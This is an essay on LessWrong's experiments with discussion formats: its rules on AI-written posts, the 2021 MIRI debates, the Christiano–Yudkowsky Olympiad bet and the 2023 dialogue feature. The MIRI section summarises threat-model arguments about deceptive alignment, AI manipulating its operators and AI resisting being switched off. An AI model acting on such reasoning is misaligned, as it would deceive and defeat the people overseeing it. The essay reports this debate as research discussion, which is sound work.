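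The team's main reason for the rules is that readers treat a post as testimony and may ask its author why they are so confident of a claim. If a model wrote the claim, the author may reread it and find they are not confident of it at all. A critic would then have spent an hour refuting a claim nobody believed. AI also widens the gap in effort that Habryka described, since a model can write a plausible objection in seconds, while a careful author may still need an hour to answer it.

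Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that the rules treated very different kinds of AI help alike. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose in his style, and edits the result. As he read the policy, he would have had to label several of his popular posts as AI output. He said he would have broken the rule instead, or published on a personal blog and perhaps linked to it.

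Moderators answered that Nanda's posts were fine and had scored zero on the site's detector. When Nanda suggested that authors could declare that they stood by every word, a moderator replied that people, including many with high karma, were surprisingly bad at judging this. The moderators may be right, but a careful author still depends on a detector and on a moderator's sense of what sounds like a machine. The EA Forum chose a looser policy, which it updated in July 2026. It requires authors to disclose AI use and makes low-quality posts less visible, but otherwise lets readers decide.

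Some people also use AI because readers respond better to the result. In the discussion of the first policy, a user who relied on Claude to put thoughts into ordinary language compared two of their comments from the same thread. The one written with Claude had 13 upvotes, and the one without had 1. Two comments don't prove much, but that user might understandably hesitate to write alone.

### What an invitation would have to fix

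Two alignment researchers once disagreed on LessWrong about whether comments ever change important beliefs. They had been arguing about deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training only to protect other goals. One had thought about the topic for years and didn't expect a short chain of comments to change their mind. This researcher thought private, in-person conversation was the only good way to discuss such disagreements.

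The other said they had spent four years developing a view of alignment and then abandoned all of it within two weeks in early 2022, mostly because of arguments exchanged in shared Google documents. They thought people in comment sections put a lot of effort into not looking wrong. If that is right, having an audience while still forming a view is more of a problem than writing is.

An invitation-only format could therefore keep the discussion in writing while limiting who could reply. Each participant would answer only one or two people, knowing beforehand who they were and that they had thought about the subject. Participants would also need a way to stop without appearing to concede, and someone would have to publish the result. The format would still leave out people like the graduate student with the list of disagreements, whom nobody would have known to invite.

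## The MIRI conversations of 2021 and 2022

In September 2021 MIRI tried a format of this kind. It set up channels on Discord, a chat service, and invited researchers from other groups to argue with Yudkowsky, mainly about how hard alignment is and how suddenly powerful AI will arrive. The participants knew that MIRI meant to publish the logs, which appeared between November 2021 and March 2022 on MIRI's blog, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum. MIRI's index to the series includes these conversations:

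| Date in 2021 | Main participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5–12 September | Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky | How hard alignment is |
| 14 September | Ngo, Yudkowsky | How AI gains new abilities |
| 14–15 September | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Gradual or abrupt progress |
| 20–21 September | Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Yudkowsky | The same, continued |
| 25 September | Ngo, with replies from others | Ngo's own view of alignment |
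| 19 October – 27 November | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Near-term predictions and human intelligence |
| 6–14 November | Rohin Shah, Yudkowsky | Why alignment might fail |

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, moderated the sessions between Yudkowsky and Ngo, an AI safety researcher. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field. Beth Barnes, Carl Shulman, Holden Karnofsky, Jaan Tallinn and Bensinger also contributed. All were established figures, and outsiders could take part only by commenting after publication.

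Bensinger writes in *2021 MIRI Conversations* that he edited and posted the logs and that Matthew Graves did much of the formatting. They fixed typos, reworded a few confusing sentences, moved some messages closer to the ones they answered, and removed the names of people who preferred not to appear. They left the rest of the chat unchanged, and MIRI calls the result deliberately "unedited and raw". The first log has roughly 20,000 words and covers two sessions of about four hours each, including breaks. It also contains the summaries that Ngo and Soares wrote afterwards, other people's comments on them, and some discussion of time zones and Yudkowsky's diet.

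Even a complete log omits what participants chose not to write. Ngo avoided geopolitics partly because he felt less comfortable making public claims about it. Yudkowsky wouldn't speculate in print about clever ways to build more powerful AI. Soares offered to cut sensitive passages, but Yudkowsky was reluctant to have discussions they would later delete, because the remaining text would make less sense to readers.

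### Ngo and Yudkowsky on why alignment should be hard

Yudkowsky expected that once somebody built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human's, only a few groups would have it for the first three months to two years. After that, too many people would have a system that could destroy the world if they gave it more computing power. He argued that one of the first groups would therefore have to use its AGI to stop the others, which he called a pivotal act. His stock example was building microscopic self-replicating machines that melt all GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He said he had a different act in mind and used this one to show how much power a pivotal act would take.

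An AI that can do this has to search for plans that lead to a a particular result. Yudkowsky calls this consequentialism and thinks a strong enough search is dangerous whatever its purpose. He compared the problem to building an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Somebody could build one in principle, but the first red-car driver that ordinary training produces will probably drive blue cars too.

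Ngo agreed that it would be very hard to align an arbitrarily capable AI, but hoped that an AI somewhat above human level might do the alignment research before any AI could take over the world. Ngo thought that people conflate understanding with ambition because humans have both. Humans evolved in conditions that rewarded seeking power, and each generation has to relearn most of what its parents knew, which favours flexible, general minds. Ngo argued that training a system on mathematics or science puts much less pressure on it to seek power, and cited as evidence GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do some reasoning but had few goals of its own.

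They came fairly close to agreeing about mathematics. Yudkowsky accepted that a shallow system might prove one very hard theorem by memorising huge numbers of patterns, and said that if proofs alone could save the world, he would want everyone to work on that. But he didn't know of a pivotal act that required only proofs. He thought alignment research was a much worse thing to ask for, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail.

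In the second session, Ngo proposed a planner that only answers hypothetical questions. Someone gives it an imaginary situation and a goal, and it describes a plan without trying to carry it out. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and might be somewhat safer. But he said that if someone typed in the real situation, the same machine would produce plans for the real world. He said the danger was in the planning and would remain even if humans carried out the plans.

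Ngo then asked whether training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be lethal in a system able to design such tiny machines. To be safe, he said, the system would have to think about killing its operators so little that it never finished the thought.

Ngo and Yudkowsky stopped converging on the question of how capable an AI can become before Yudkowsky's description fits it. Ngo was mainly interested in the first systems to surpass humans. He argued that humans are inconsistent in many ways that depend on their upbringing, so an AI slightly smarter than humans might also be inconsistent, in ways its makers could choose. Yudkowsky thought such quirks already begin to fade in people like Einstein and the mathematician John von Neumann, and that a pivotal act needs skills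 well beyond theirs.

Soares tried to state the crux in his notes. He compared a plan that works to a laser, because all its parts have to point the same way. The laser must correct for fog and mirrors on the way to its target, but people don't want it to correct for their attempts to switch it off or redirect it. Soares guessed that Ngo might accept all this and conclude that people should save the world without laser-like plans. MIRI doubted that anything weaker would be enough.

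Neither man could settle this disagreement about future machines by argument. They also disagreed about how far to rely on an abstract idea. Ngo said that Yudkowsky had trusted one big abstraction too much in an earlier debate and was doing it again. Yudkowsky replied that this might be how it feels not to grasp an abstraction. He believed that people needed something like homework exercises to see consequentialism everywhere, but admitted that he hadn't worked out what the exercises were. His position is therefore hard to assess from the log, because unconvinced readers can't tell whether the argument is weak or they lack the practice. The next conversation didn't resolve this. *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a page of reading notes on Issawiki, describes Yudkowsky defending his concepts as useful in the real world and Ngo finding them wrong, or at least messier to apply.

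Ngo had spent most of the debate questioning Yudkowsky's views, so he later wrote up his own in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He began by observing that AI had solved challenges such as chess with far less generality than people had expected. He thought the same might happen in many kinds of scientific research.

The log records corrections especially well. Ngo first summarized Yudkowsky as saying that alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this amounted to giving up, and objected again to the next version. They eventually agreed to write that the techniques would be very far from adequate on the current trajectory. The rejected wordings are crossed out in the published text, so readers can see which misreading Yudkowsky cared about. Ngo also admits in the log that his claim about minds that follow rules rather than pursue outcomes had been far too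 general.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradual or abrupt progress

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* argued that AI would transform the world gradually before it became overwhelmingly powerful. He made this measurable by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. Christiano quoted figures of 3 or 4% for world economic growth in the debate, so his "slow" takeoff would still be faster than anything in economic history.

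His reason was that a slightly worse version of any technology usually comes first and is already valuable. If an AI could improve itself from human level to something vastly stronger in a day, an earlier one would already have done it in a month. He expected AI to speed up AI research in the same way. It might take a year to double the whole field's productivity, then six months to double it again, then three. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the whole series would take two years. Progress would still run away at the end, but people would notice it speeding up beforehand.

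On 14 September Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in the chat. He accepted that there would always be precursors but denied that they would have comparable effects. His best analogy was a nuclear pile, in which each neutron releases others. If each neutron releases 0.999 others on average, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. The two piles are almost identical, so an engineer who had seen only the first might not expect the reaction in the second to grow.

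Yudkowsky also pointed to chimpanzees, which have most of the brain machinery that humans have but can't get even a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano's essay had answered that evolution wasn't trying to produce useful minds, whereas engineers will be. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point of the example, which was that a fairly small change to a mind can add many abilities at once. He expected regulation and slow institutions to keep AI from doing much for the economy, so growth would stay roughly normal until an AI killed everyone.

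When Yudkowsky and Christiano began arguing live, Christiano asked for predictions. Yudkowsky had been writing that people with views like Christiano's were repeatedly "caught flat-footed" by events such as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Christiano replied that someone who says this should say in advance what he expects. He thought AlphaGo had jumped ahead because a large laboratory had entered a field of small teams and lone programmers, and that nobody could jump ahead that way in an industry where companies had already spent trillions.

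They spent much of the next two hours looking for a test and had trouble finding one, partly because both expected existing trends to continue in the short run. Yudkowsky's most distinctive prediction was about the end of the world, so he couldn't collect on a bet if he was right. Christiano suggested a year of 10% world economic growth as a test. Yudkowsky agreed this would fit Christiano's story much better than his own, but his own model didn't rule it out.

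They also considered Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant. Christiano expected its revenue to start below $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said he shouldn't be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it advanced rapidly within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Betting on whether revenue would grow smoothly or in jumps was also difficult because competition can keep a company's earnings low even when its product is very useful.

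Christiano's model led him to fairly narrow predictions about events that might not bear on the main question, while Yudkowsky's was compatible with almost anything happening before the event they cared about. Yudkowsky could still be right, since some dangers give little warning. But he can't claim much credit for a surprising event unless he gave it a higher probability beforehand than Christiano did.

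The chat ended after midnight without a bet. In the EA Forum's copy of the conversation with Cotra six days later, Christiano starts by saying that Yudkowsky still overestimates how big a jump AlphaGo was.

### The Olympiad bet

The two men found their test in the comments under the published log, where Christiano offered to bet on any question about AI, science or technology. When the discussion turned to programs that prove theorems, Yudkowsky said he thought these had a lot of untapped potential and he would not be surprised if an AI won gold at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano put the chance of that at about 1%. Yudkowsky then gave at least a 16% chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025.

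Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out the terms in early 2022, after he had looked up old problems and medal thresholds and raised his estimate. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition for AI systems. Silver and bronze medals would not count for either man. Christiano put the chance of gold at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. Christiano also gave an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picked the sixth and last.

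They were betting credibility rather than money. If the AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given the event twice Christiano's probability, so an observer who had trusted them equally might trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano called this one bit of credit, since a bit corresponds to a factor of two. Christiano stood to gain less because both men thought gold unlikely. If the AI failed, he would have given 92% to what happened and Yudkowsky 84%, a ratio of only 1.1, or about an eighth of a bit.

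The bet's wording caused some trouble later. Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", which could include an AI finished in the autumn, after that year's contest. A public prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, tracked the bet, and Christiano explained there that he had meant an AI built before the contest. Yudkowsky had never specified further.

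In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. According to the announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked for two four-and-a-half-hour sessions without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The market resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation, so Yudkowsky won. But the model solved only the first five problems, and Christiano had said beforehand that he would change his mind less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest one.

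Christiano had also written that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. These large changes are a little odd, because he went on to write that the bet mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He added that theorem proving had little economic importance and no real trend to extrapolate, and that few people had invested in it, so a sudden jump wouldn't contradict his view that progress is smooth in crowded fields.

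The result may reflect Christiano's knowledge of theorem proving more than his general model. When he set out the bet, he was uneasy because he believed that most people working in deep learning would put the probability above 16%, even without inside knowledge, though he guessed that most academics in AI would side with him. Progress to gold was also not obviously abrupt, since an AI had reached silver standard in 2024. Christiano had said in 2022 that he wouldn't be too surprised by a bronze one year and a silver or gold the next, depending partly on which problems came up. Some commenters had expected an AI to earn many of its points with specialised solvers for geometry and algebra. A general language model reached gold without them, which surprised people, but the bet didn't cover which methods an AI would use.

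Another commenter objected to trusting Yudkowsky twice as much, because neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's view much and moved the passage to a footnote. Yudkowsky wanted readers to know that he and Christiano had reached this bet only after he named several events that fitted Christiano's view better than his own, such as someone spending $10 trillion to train one model. By the time the two had agreed on terms, one reader had lost track of the underlying disagreement.

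### What readers made of the transcripts

During the conversations, some participants said what they had learned, though none of them reported changing sides. After the second session, Ngo felt he understood the outline of Yudkowsky's views on consequentialism much better, but not the details. Christiano mainly learned that, even if someone could come out of nowhere with an AI that ended the world, Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to do so with a hugely profitable one, because regulation and inertia would get in the way. Tallinn had picked up Ngo's point about genes and human learning.

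Readers found the logs hard to read. One needed an hour to absorb the first 90 minutes of chat between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Another thought Yudkowsky was basically right but argued his case poorly, and praised Ngo's patience. A third noticed that when Ngo asked whether a point was a crux, Yudkowsky replied with a very long sentence instead of a yes or no. Yudkowsky had anticipated some of this in a preface, where he explained that he often seemed to be dodging Ngo's questions because Ngo had come with questions and he had come with points he wanted to make.

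Commenters sometimes persuaded each other when the debaters could not. One of the clearest changes of mind in the whole record came in an exchange between two users that involved neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky. The first understood why a careless person might run a dangerous AI but not why nobody could run one safely, and asked why training could teach an AI competence but not good values. The second replied that almost any demanding goal rewards competence, while very few ways of scoring an AI reward exactly the values people want. The first then considered how people change when they gain power, and concluded that an AI with roughly the right values might behave well only while it was weaker than its teachers. They wrote that they were moving towards the second user's view.

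Most people would probably encounter these arguments through summaries. Yudkowsky expected this and asked readers not to present anything he said as his main idea, because he talks about whatever the other person is stuck on. Ngo and Soares wrote the first summaries, inside the logs. Shah (2022) summarized the debate with Ngo for the *Alignment Newsletter* and, in keeping with Yudkowsky's request, introduced the points as his argument "in this dialogue". *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) begins with a discussion of an earlier version of that summary, which Shah then revised.

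The blogger Scott Alexander wrote separate posts about Yudkowsky's disagreements with Ngo, Cotra and Christiano. The last, Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, starts with Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which helps newcomers because Yudkowsky repeatedly mentions Hanson in the chat and barely explains who he is. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, an entry in a Berkeley competition for summaries, collects the cases from other fields that the debaters used to test their models. Other people made audio versions, and listeners offered about $230 to anyone who would give each speaker a different voice.

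When the series ended in March 2022, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* opened a general discussion of it. Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano, Soares and Shah had all expressed interest in taking questions there, and the discussion drew about 200 comments. The argument about predictions also continued under the Christiano log. One user said Yudkowsky's past claims were too vague to count as a forecasting record, and Bensinger replied that people were applying this standard to Yudkowsky and not to his critics.

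A reviewer for the 2021 Review, in which users reassessed that year's posts, thought the first Ngo conversation might be the best of the series. The reviewer found many of Yudkowsky's and Soares's points important and even obvious, but was confused about what to do with them. According to the reviewer, people who accept these points have fewer promising things to work on, and many researchers' jobs and funding depend on the arguments being false. If the reviewer is right, a clearer transcript would not have been enough to make the field respond. But this explanation is convenient for people who already agree with Yudkowsky, and Ngo and Christiano gave reasons for disagreeing that had nothing to do with jobs or funding.

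The member of the site team who wrote the notice recommending the first conversation to readers hoped to make such exchanges easier to hold and publish. Ruby (2023), another team member, recalled in *[New LW Feature] "Debates"* that getting the logs from Discord into LessWrong's editor had been a "laborious process", and announced software that would let people hold debates on the site itself.

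## The dialogue feature of 2023 and its use

Ruby announced a new feature called "Debates" on 1 April 2023. It was real, but some readers assumed it was a joke, partly because the debaters in the demonstration were two chatbots, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude+. Ruby described two ways to hold a debate. The participants could write in private, edit the text and then publish it, or they could argue live on the site while other users commented. Readers could attach a comment to a single turn, which would let them object to one message in the middle of a long log. The front page would also show how many turns had appeared since a reader's last visit. The site team planned to arrange a few debates itself and perhaps open the feature to everyone later.

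Ruby moderated the demonstration. The first topic was AI safety via debate, a proposal to have two AI systems argue in front of a human judge so that each exposes the flaws in the other's case. Ruby gave Claude+ the optimistic side, but within five minutes it had written a paragraph that called the belief that human judges alone could oversee advanced AI hubris. Ruby found the quick agreement suspicious and changed the subject to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model using written principles.

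A reader objected to GPT-4's warning that a model could exploit loopholes in such principles, commenting that the principles only guide the model's training and so don't need to be free of loopholes. Ruby passed the comment on to GPT-4, whose reply called it a valid point and then repeated the warning. By the end, Ruby had also asked for a summary as a sea shanty and staged a wedding between the two models. The exchange showed that a reader could intervene at a particular turn, but the debaters had no settled views to defend or give up.

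The dialogue feature was briefly called a debate feature. One reader argued that debates split people into camps and make them want to win, which didn't suit a site that asks users to explain rather than persuade. Someone defending the feature agreed that the word was wrong. They expected people to use it for public conversations in which all the participants had signed up beforehand and nobody could vote on individual contributions, so it wouldn't become a popularity contest. Another user suggested "dialogue", which became the feature's name.

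### Writing in a shared editor

In October 2023 the team opened the feature to every user under the new name. According to *Announcing Dialogues*, a user clicked "New Dialogue" in the site's menu, typed a title and named the people to invite. Those people were supposed to have agreed already. They got a notification and found the dialogue among their drafts. Everyone wrote in one document, much as in Google Docs, and could see the others' text as they typed it.

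This meant nobody had to wait for a turn. Ana could begin answering a reply while Ben was still writing it, as long as she let him post first. The announcement's author thought this kept the advantages of interrupting each other while still letting everyone finish. But it could also leave parts of the argument out of the record. If Ben starts typing that tests cost too much and sees Ana drafting a price, he may delete the objection before posting it. This saves them a few minutes, but a later reader who worries about the cost won't find an answer.

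Participants could edit their own words freely. If Ana changed or cut something Ben had written, the editor showed the change as a suggestion for him to accept or reject. They could remove the talk about dinner without either rewriting the other's argument. Bensinger had done this kind of tidying for the MIRI logs. But readers of a tidied dialogue would not normally see what the participants had removed, so they could miss the sort of correction that Ngo's summary preserves in its crossed-out wordings.

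The participants agreed to publish a dialogue when both were happy with it. Oliver Habryka advised them to publish after three or four substantial exchanges and add further replies to the published text. This would stop a dialogue from "ballooning into something giant" and let the participants see how much readers liked it before they spent more time on it. Readers could subscribe to new replies, and the front page had a section for recent dialogues.

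The main reason for the dialogue feature was that explaining a view to one person seemed easier than writing for everyone. The announcement's author hoped that people would set out their views in much more depth, with the nuance that others usually get only by overhearing a conversation. This is plausible, because a confused partner will ask questions, while an essayist has to guess which steps will confuse readers. But two people who have worked together for years will skip whatever they both know, and a newcomer may need it explained.

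Habryka said another reason to publish was that many people would spend hours on a conversation only if they had a post to show for it. He also found that dialogues went best when both people wrote at the same time, since each could respond to the other's doubts as they came up.

The etiquette also gave participants a way to stop. They were expected not to leave a partner waiting for more than a day without saying when they would be back or that they no longer wanted to finish. They could therefore withdraw without conceding, which is harder for the author of a post with many comments. At first, because of a bug, only the person listed as main author could archive an abandoned draft. When another user asked how to leave, a developer promised to fix the bug.

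### Finding someone to talk to

Because a dialogue needs at least two willing people, the team invited users to advertise for partners under the announcement, and about twenty did. They offered to discuss deep learning theory, nuclear power, the state of polygraph technology, meditation and how evil a person ought to be. The user who raised the last question had so far concluded that a person should not be evil at all, and someone offered to argue the other side. Habryka listed several topics, including the basic case that AI threatens human survival, and was willing to set aside 5 to 10 hours for a partner who had written good posts or done other things he had heard about. People who didn't want to advertise could fill in a private form, and staff would look for a match.

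The team also tried producing dialogues in person. One organiser held an event for 10 to 15 people, who listed topics, chose conversations from the list and published six dialogues. If most of these had two authors, nearly everyone there must have taken part in one.

The same organiser then invited all LessWrong users to an online version on 5 November. *Online Dialogues Party* (2023) advertised it as a chance to write something with "much lower effort" than a post. Guests moved around a two-dimensional map and could talk by video to whoever was nearby. The party lasted from noon to four in California, or nine in the evening to one in the morning in Berlin, with prizes at the end for the spookiest, most beautiful, "least wrong" and first published dialogues. A post about the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much to bet, probably came out of the party, since it linked to the party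 page and appeared about half an hour before the scheduled end. One reader wished the party had begun a couple of hours earlier, since it was late in the evening where they lived.

On 16 November the team launched a page to introduce users to each other automatically. The developer who led the work, posting as Bird Concept, wrote in *New LessWrong feature* that a retreat organiser had once called the small hallway conversations the most valuable part of an event. Lightcone had designed its conference campus with many small nooks for this reason. A good host also works out which guests should meet, and Bird Concept wanted to see whether software could do this for a whole website.

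The matching page listed other users, and each user could tick anyone they wanted to talk to. If Ana ticked Ben, he would find out only if he ticked her too. To help her choose, the page showed the people she had upvoted most over the past 18 months, how far she had agreed with them, the topics they usually commented on and which of their posts she had read most recently. When two people matched, each filled in a short form about topics and formats. The software then created a dialogue that summarised their answers and suggested what to do next.

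Most of the suggested topics came from a poll that Ben Pace had posted nine days earlier, in which users voted on disagreements they wanted to see debated and gave their own views. Bird Concept suspected that the site had a "dialogue overhang", meaning that important conversations would happen if somebody introduced the people. Each new dialogue would also produce more votes and comments, which the software could use to suggest more pairs. This depended on people using the page enough to start the process, and on votes being a good guide to who should talk. They may not be, since a user can upvote someone without having thought of anything to ask them.

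### Privacy, and choosing people before topics

Readers quickly asked how much the matching page revealed. Bird Concept said the team could freely use public data, such as comments and reactions, and almost never looked at individual votes. The team would decide case by case on anything in between. It had ruled out telling two users that they often upvoted each other, but was considering showing people more of the users who had already ticked them, to produce more matches.

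The condition was that seeing a user's name on the page should raise the odds that this user had ticked the reader by a factor of no more than about five. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular user has ticked her. The odds are 1 to 99, and seeing the name would raise them to at most 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%, so she would have a hint but could not be confident. The team had sketched a way to meet this condition even if she kept refreshing the page, but had not built it.

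One user objected to deciding case by case, because that only works if the team foresees every way of combining the data, and people regularly find ways the designers missed. The user cited research in which outsiders identified Netflix subscribers from supposedly anonymous film ratings. Even if this leak did little harm, the user thought the decision wasn't the team's to make, because some people have reasons for privacy that nobody else would guess. The safe rule, in this user's view, was to use only public data and whatever users had explicitly agreed to share.

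Members of the team replied that people could learn at most who had ticked them, and that a small team shouldn't spend time protecting such minor information from a determined programmer. One added that the team makes the same kind of judgement whenever it installs other people's code, which may have security holes. The critic answered that a website can't avoid using other people's code but can easily avoid exposing private data. The critic seems right in principle, though the team also seems right that little was at stake. Another user proposed a checkbox for people who didn't mind those they had ticked finding out, which would have met the objection. The team said this would be easy to build but wasn't sure how it would change the experience.

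A second complaint was about a leak that already existed. One user was notified that somebody new wanted a dialogue with them, opened the page and found that only one person on their short list of upvoted users had recently been active there. The user thought this gave away far more than a factor of five, and that someone could write a script to compare the notifications with the activity marks. The team answered that it sent the notifications only once a week, so the timing would not help, and that the interested person might be somebody the user had never upvoted. This addresses the concern about the script, but a user with a short list could still make a very good guess about who it was.

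Other people thought the matching page kept too much secret. One user said their only hesitation about messaging a possible partner was that the notification might be annoying. The page sent a notification anyway, which this user thought was more annoying because it didn't reveal who was interested or why. They hoped that nobody who had ticked them wanted to discuss anything important, because the discussion probably wouldn't happen.

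Ticks also failed to match some people who were willing to talk. Two users were happy to talk to almost anyone who came with a topic, but had nothing particular to ask them and so didn't want to tick their names. If Ana ticked one of these users, nothing would happen, whereas a direct message would probably lead to a dialogue. One of the two suggested separating "interested" from "enthusiastic" and requiring only one person in a pair to be enthusiastic. This would have been an improvement, since one person usually has the idea for a conversation and the other agrees to it.

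Another reader asked why users had to choose a person before a topic. The reader suggested that everyone publicly list the topics that interested them, and that the page rank these topics so users could pick one and then tick possible partners. Pace's poll had gone some way towards this and attracted 131 comments, which suggests that people had plenty of disagreements they wanted to discuss. But the matching page used the poll to supply topics only after two people had matched. Starting with topics would also have helped newcomers, who may know what they disagree with before they know anybody on the site.

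Keeping ticks private did not remove everyone's shyness, either. One user said they would never contact their suggested partners, who were all much more knowledgeable, for fear of distracting them from alignment research. The graduate student who kept a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky had a similar worry about not being known. A private tick doesn't bother the other person, but someone who thinks the conversation would waste an expert's time still won't make one.

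The team did fix one fault immediately, after a user discovered that people could match with themselves for a dialogue.

### How much people used it

The team gave dialogues far more attention than it gives most new features. One member wrote that they had been the "big focus of late", at a time when about six people were working on the site. Staff also wrote many of the early dialogues. *Announcing Dialogues* lists five examples, each including at least one member of the site team. Three were between two staff members. Across the five, staff filled nine of the 14 places, and four of the five outsiders appeared in a single dialogue about doing research at MIRI.

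This is understandable for launch examples, since the team had run only about ten dialogues by then. But it means the first dialogues mostly recorded the views of people who already worked together and could easily have talked in person. They also provide little evidence about whether strangers would use the feature without encouragement from staff.

There is no reliable public count of the dialogues that followed. LessWrong's *Dialogue (format)* tag page, which collects posts under a shared label, can't show how many were written each year and is of little use for finding them. Its description dates from February 2021, more than two years before the feature, and covers fictional conversations between characters with different views. In September 2026 the page listed about 60 posts, many of them by Yudkowsky or other authors who had written both sides. Only two are clearly exchanges between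 two named users, dated 30 October and 2 December 2023, and none of the five launch examples is listed.

The unofficial LessWrong survey for 2023 gives a better idea of how many people knew about the feature. It had 558 respondents over 32 days, and 389 of them answered a question about which of the site's features they knew how to use. About 20% of them, or roughly 80 people, knew how to make a dialogue. Some people may have skipped the question because they knew none of the features, and if nobody who skipped it knew how to make one, the share of all respondents was closer to 14%.

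The figure looks low for a feature that the team had promoted heavily, but only about 35% of respondents had ever published a post of any kind, and people who only read or comment had little reason to learn where the button was. If those who knew about dialogues were mostly people who wrote posts, more than half of the likely authors had heard of them. The feature was also at most a few months old, and knowledge of the site's features was patchy in general. One member of the team was surprised that people reported knowing how to view their reading history, because he didn't remember that the site had that feature.

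Someone then opened a play-money market, *In the 2024 LessWrong survey*, on what the figure would be the following year. The most likely outcome, at 36%, was that the survey would not include the question. The other outcomes were each at 14% to 17%, which suggests that traders did not know what to expect or, more probably, that very few people had traded.

The launch had drawn more excitement. People from Manifold, a prediction market site, opened several markets on how dialogues would turn out, including one "for the fun of it" about the other markets, and wrote that they might steal the idea for their own site. Traders gave a dialogue between Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, and Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, an 83% chance of finishing among the top fifty posts in the annual review for 2023. They gave the announcement of "Debates" a 6% chance.

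The EA Forum added dialogues on 21 November 2023 for a week of debate about where to donate. It used the same editor, and its team suggested opening comments such as a challenge to change the writer's mind about a favourite charity. One user offered to debate patient philanthropy, which means saving money now to give more later. The team warned from the start that it might remove dialogues if few people used them.

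On LessWrong the interest faded. A later commenter was sad that dialogues weren't "getting as much use", and another noted that by March 2024 users started one through a button on the other person's profile. Someone later reported that the option had moved again, to a separate page for dialogues. The old conversations were still on the site in 2026. The team doesn't seem to have published a count of dialogues or fully explained how it judges the experiment, and it is unclear whether the matching page still introduces users to each other.

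### Explanations for the low uptake

Users disagreed about how much work a dialogue takes. One thought dialogues were harder to write than posts, at least when the participants had different beliefs, and less pleasant to read. But this user also thought they were often better at bringing a group closer to the truth. A second user replied that each of their dialogues had taken substantially less time than almost any of their posts. The first user suggested that the second might be unusual, and said that they themselves spent the time inferring what someone might believe from their words, and then explaining their own understanding of the subject.

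Both accounts can be true. Habryka's offer of 5 to 10 hours was a lot of time for a conversation but not for a long post, and participants don't have to plan a dialogue's structure. People who would otherwise have written an essay may well have found a dialogue easier. But most users who argue on LessWrong do so in comments, which they can write without an invitation and abandon after ten minutes, so a dialogue was more work for them. Effort is therefore a better explanation for why commenters didn't switch to dialogues than for why essayists didn't.

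One user thought that dialogues earned too little karma for the work they took, and suggested letting readers vote on individual replies. This might also have helped readers skip to the best parts. But the person who defended the "Debates" feature had wanted to avoid such votes, because participants might start writing for the crowd. Another user saw no reason to reward dialogues more than posts, and thought posts were under-rewarded compared with comments. The user who had called dialogues hard to write then looked up the other user's dialogues and found that these had more karma than the ones they had been looking at.

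On the tag page, the October 2023 dialogue about research into the inner workings of AI models had 113 points and 7 comments, and the December one had 17 points and 2 comments. *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, an argument between two invented characters that Zack M. Davis published nine days before the October dialogue, had 271 points and 56 comments. Readers may prefer invented dialogues because a single author can cut digressions and make sure the argument progresses. Three posts are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a dialogue could earn a respectable score. The small number of comments may have been more discouraging than the scores.

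Several people wanted dialogues to branch. In a single chain of replies, when one participant makes four points in a turn, the other has to write a very long reply or drop some of them. One user proposed letting participants split the conversation at such moments, so that each branch could be shorter and go deeper. Another had found that the single chain also put off some friends they had invited to dialogues, and offered to work on the code. A third pointed out that people often want to answer several branches with one reply, which would require a network rather than a tree, and doubted that any design handled this better than a flat thread with links and quotations.

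Branching would probably have improved some dialogues, and the complaint from the user's friends is direct evidence that the site lost a few dialogues without it. But users who cared a lot about branching already had comment threads, and even the person who proposed the change guessed that most conversations would need a branch only a few times. A single chain is also easier to read from start to finish, which was one of the format's aims.

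The hard-to-find button explains less of the low use than the survey suggests. In 2023 "New Dialogue" was directly below "New Post" in the menu, the team was advertising the feature, and the people who had asked for partners in the comments knew about it. After the button moved to profile pages, new users were less likely to find it. But the team seems to have stopped promoting the feature by then, so low use may have been a reason for the move as well as a result of it.

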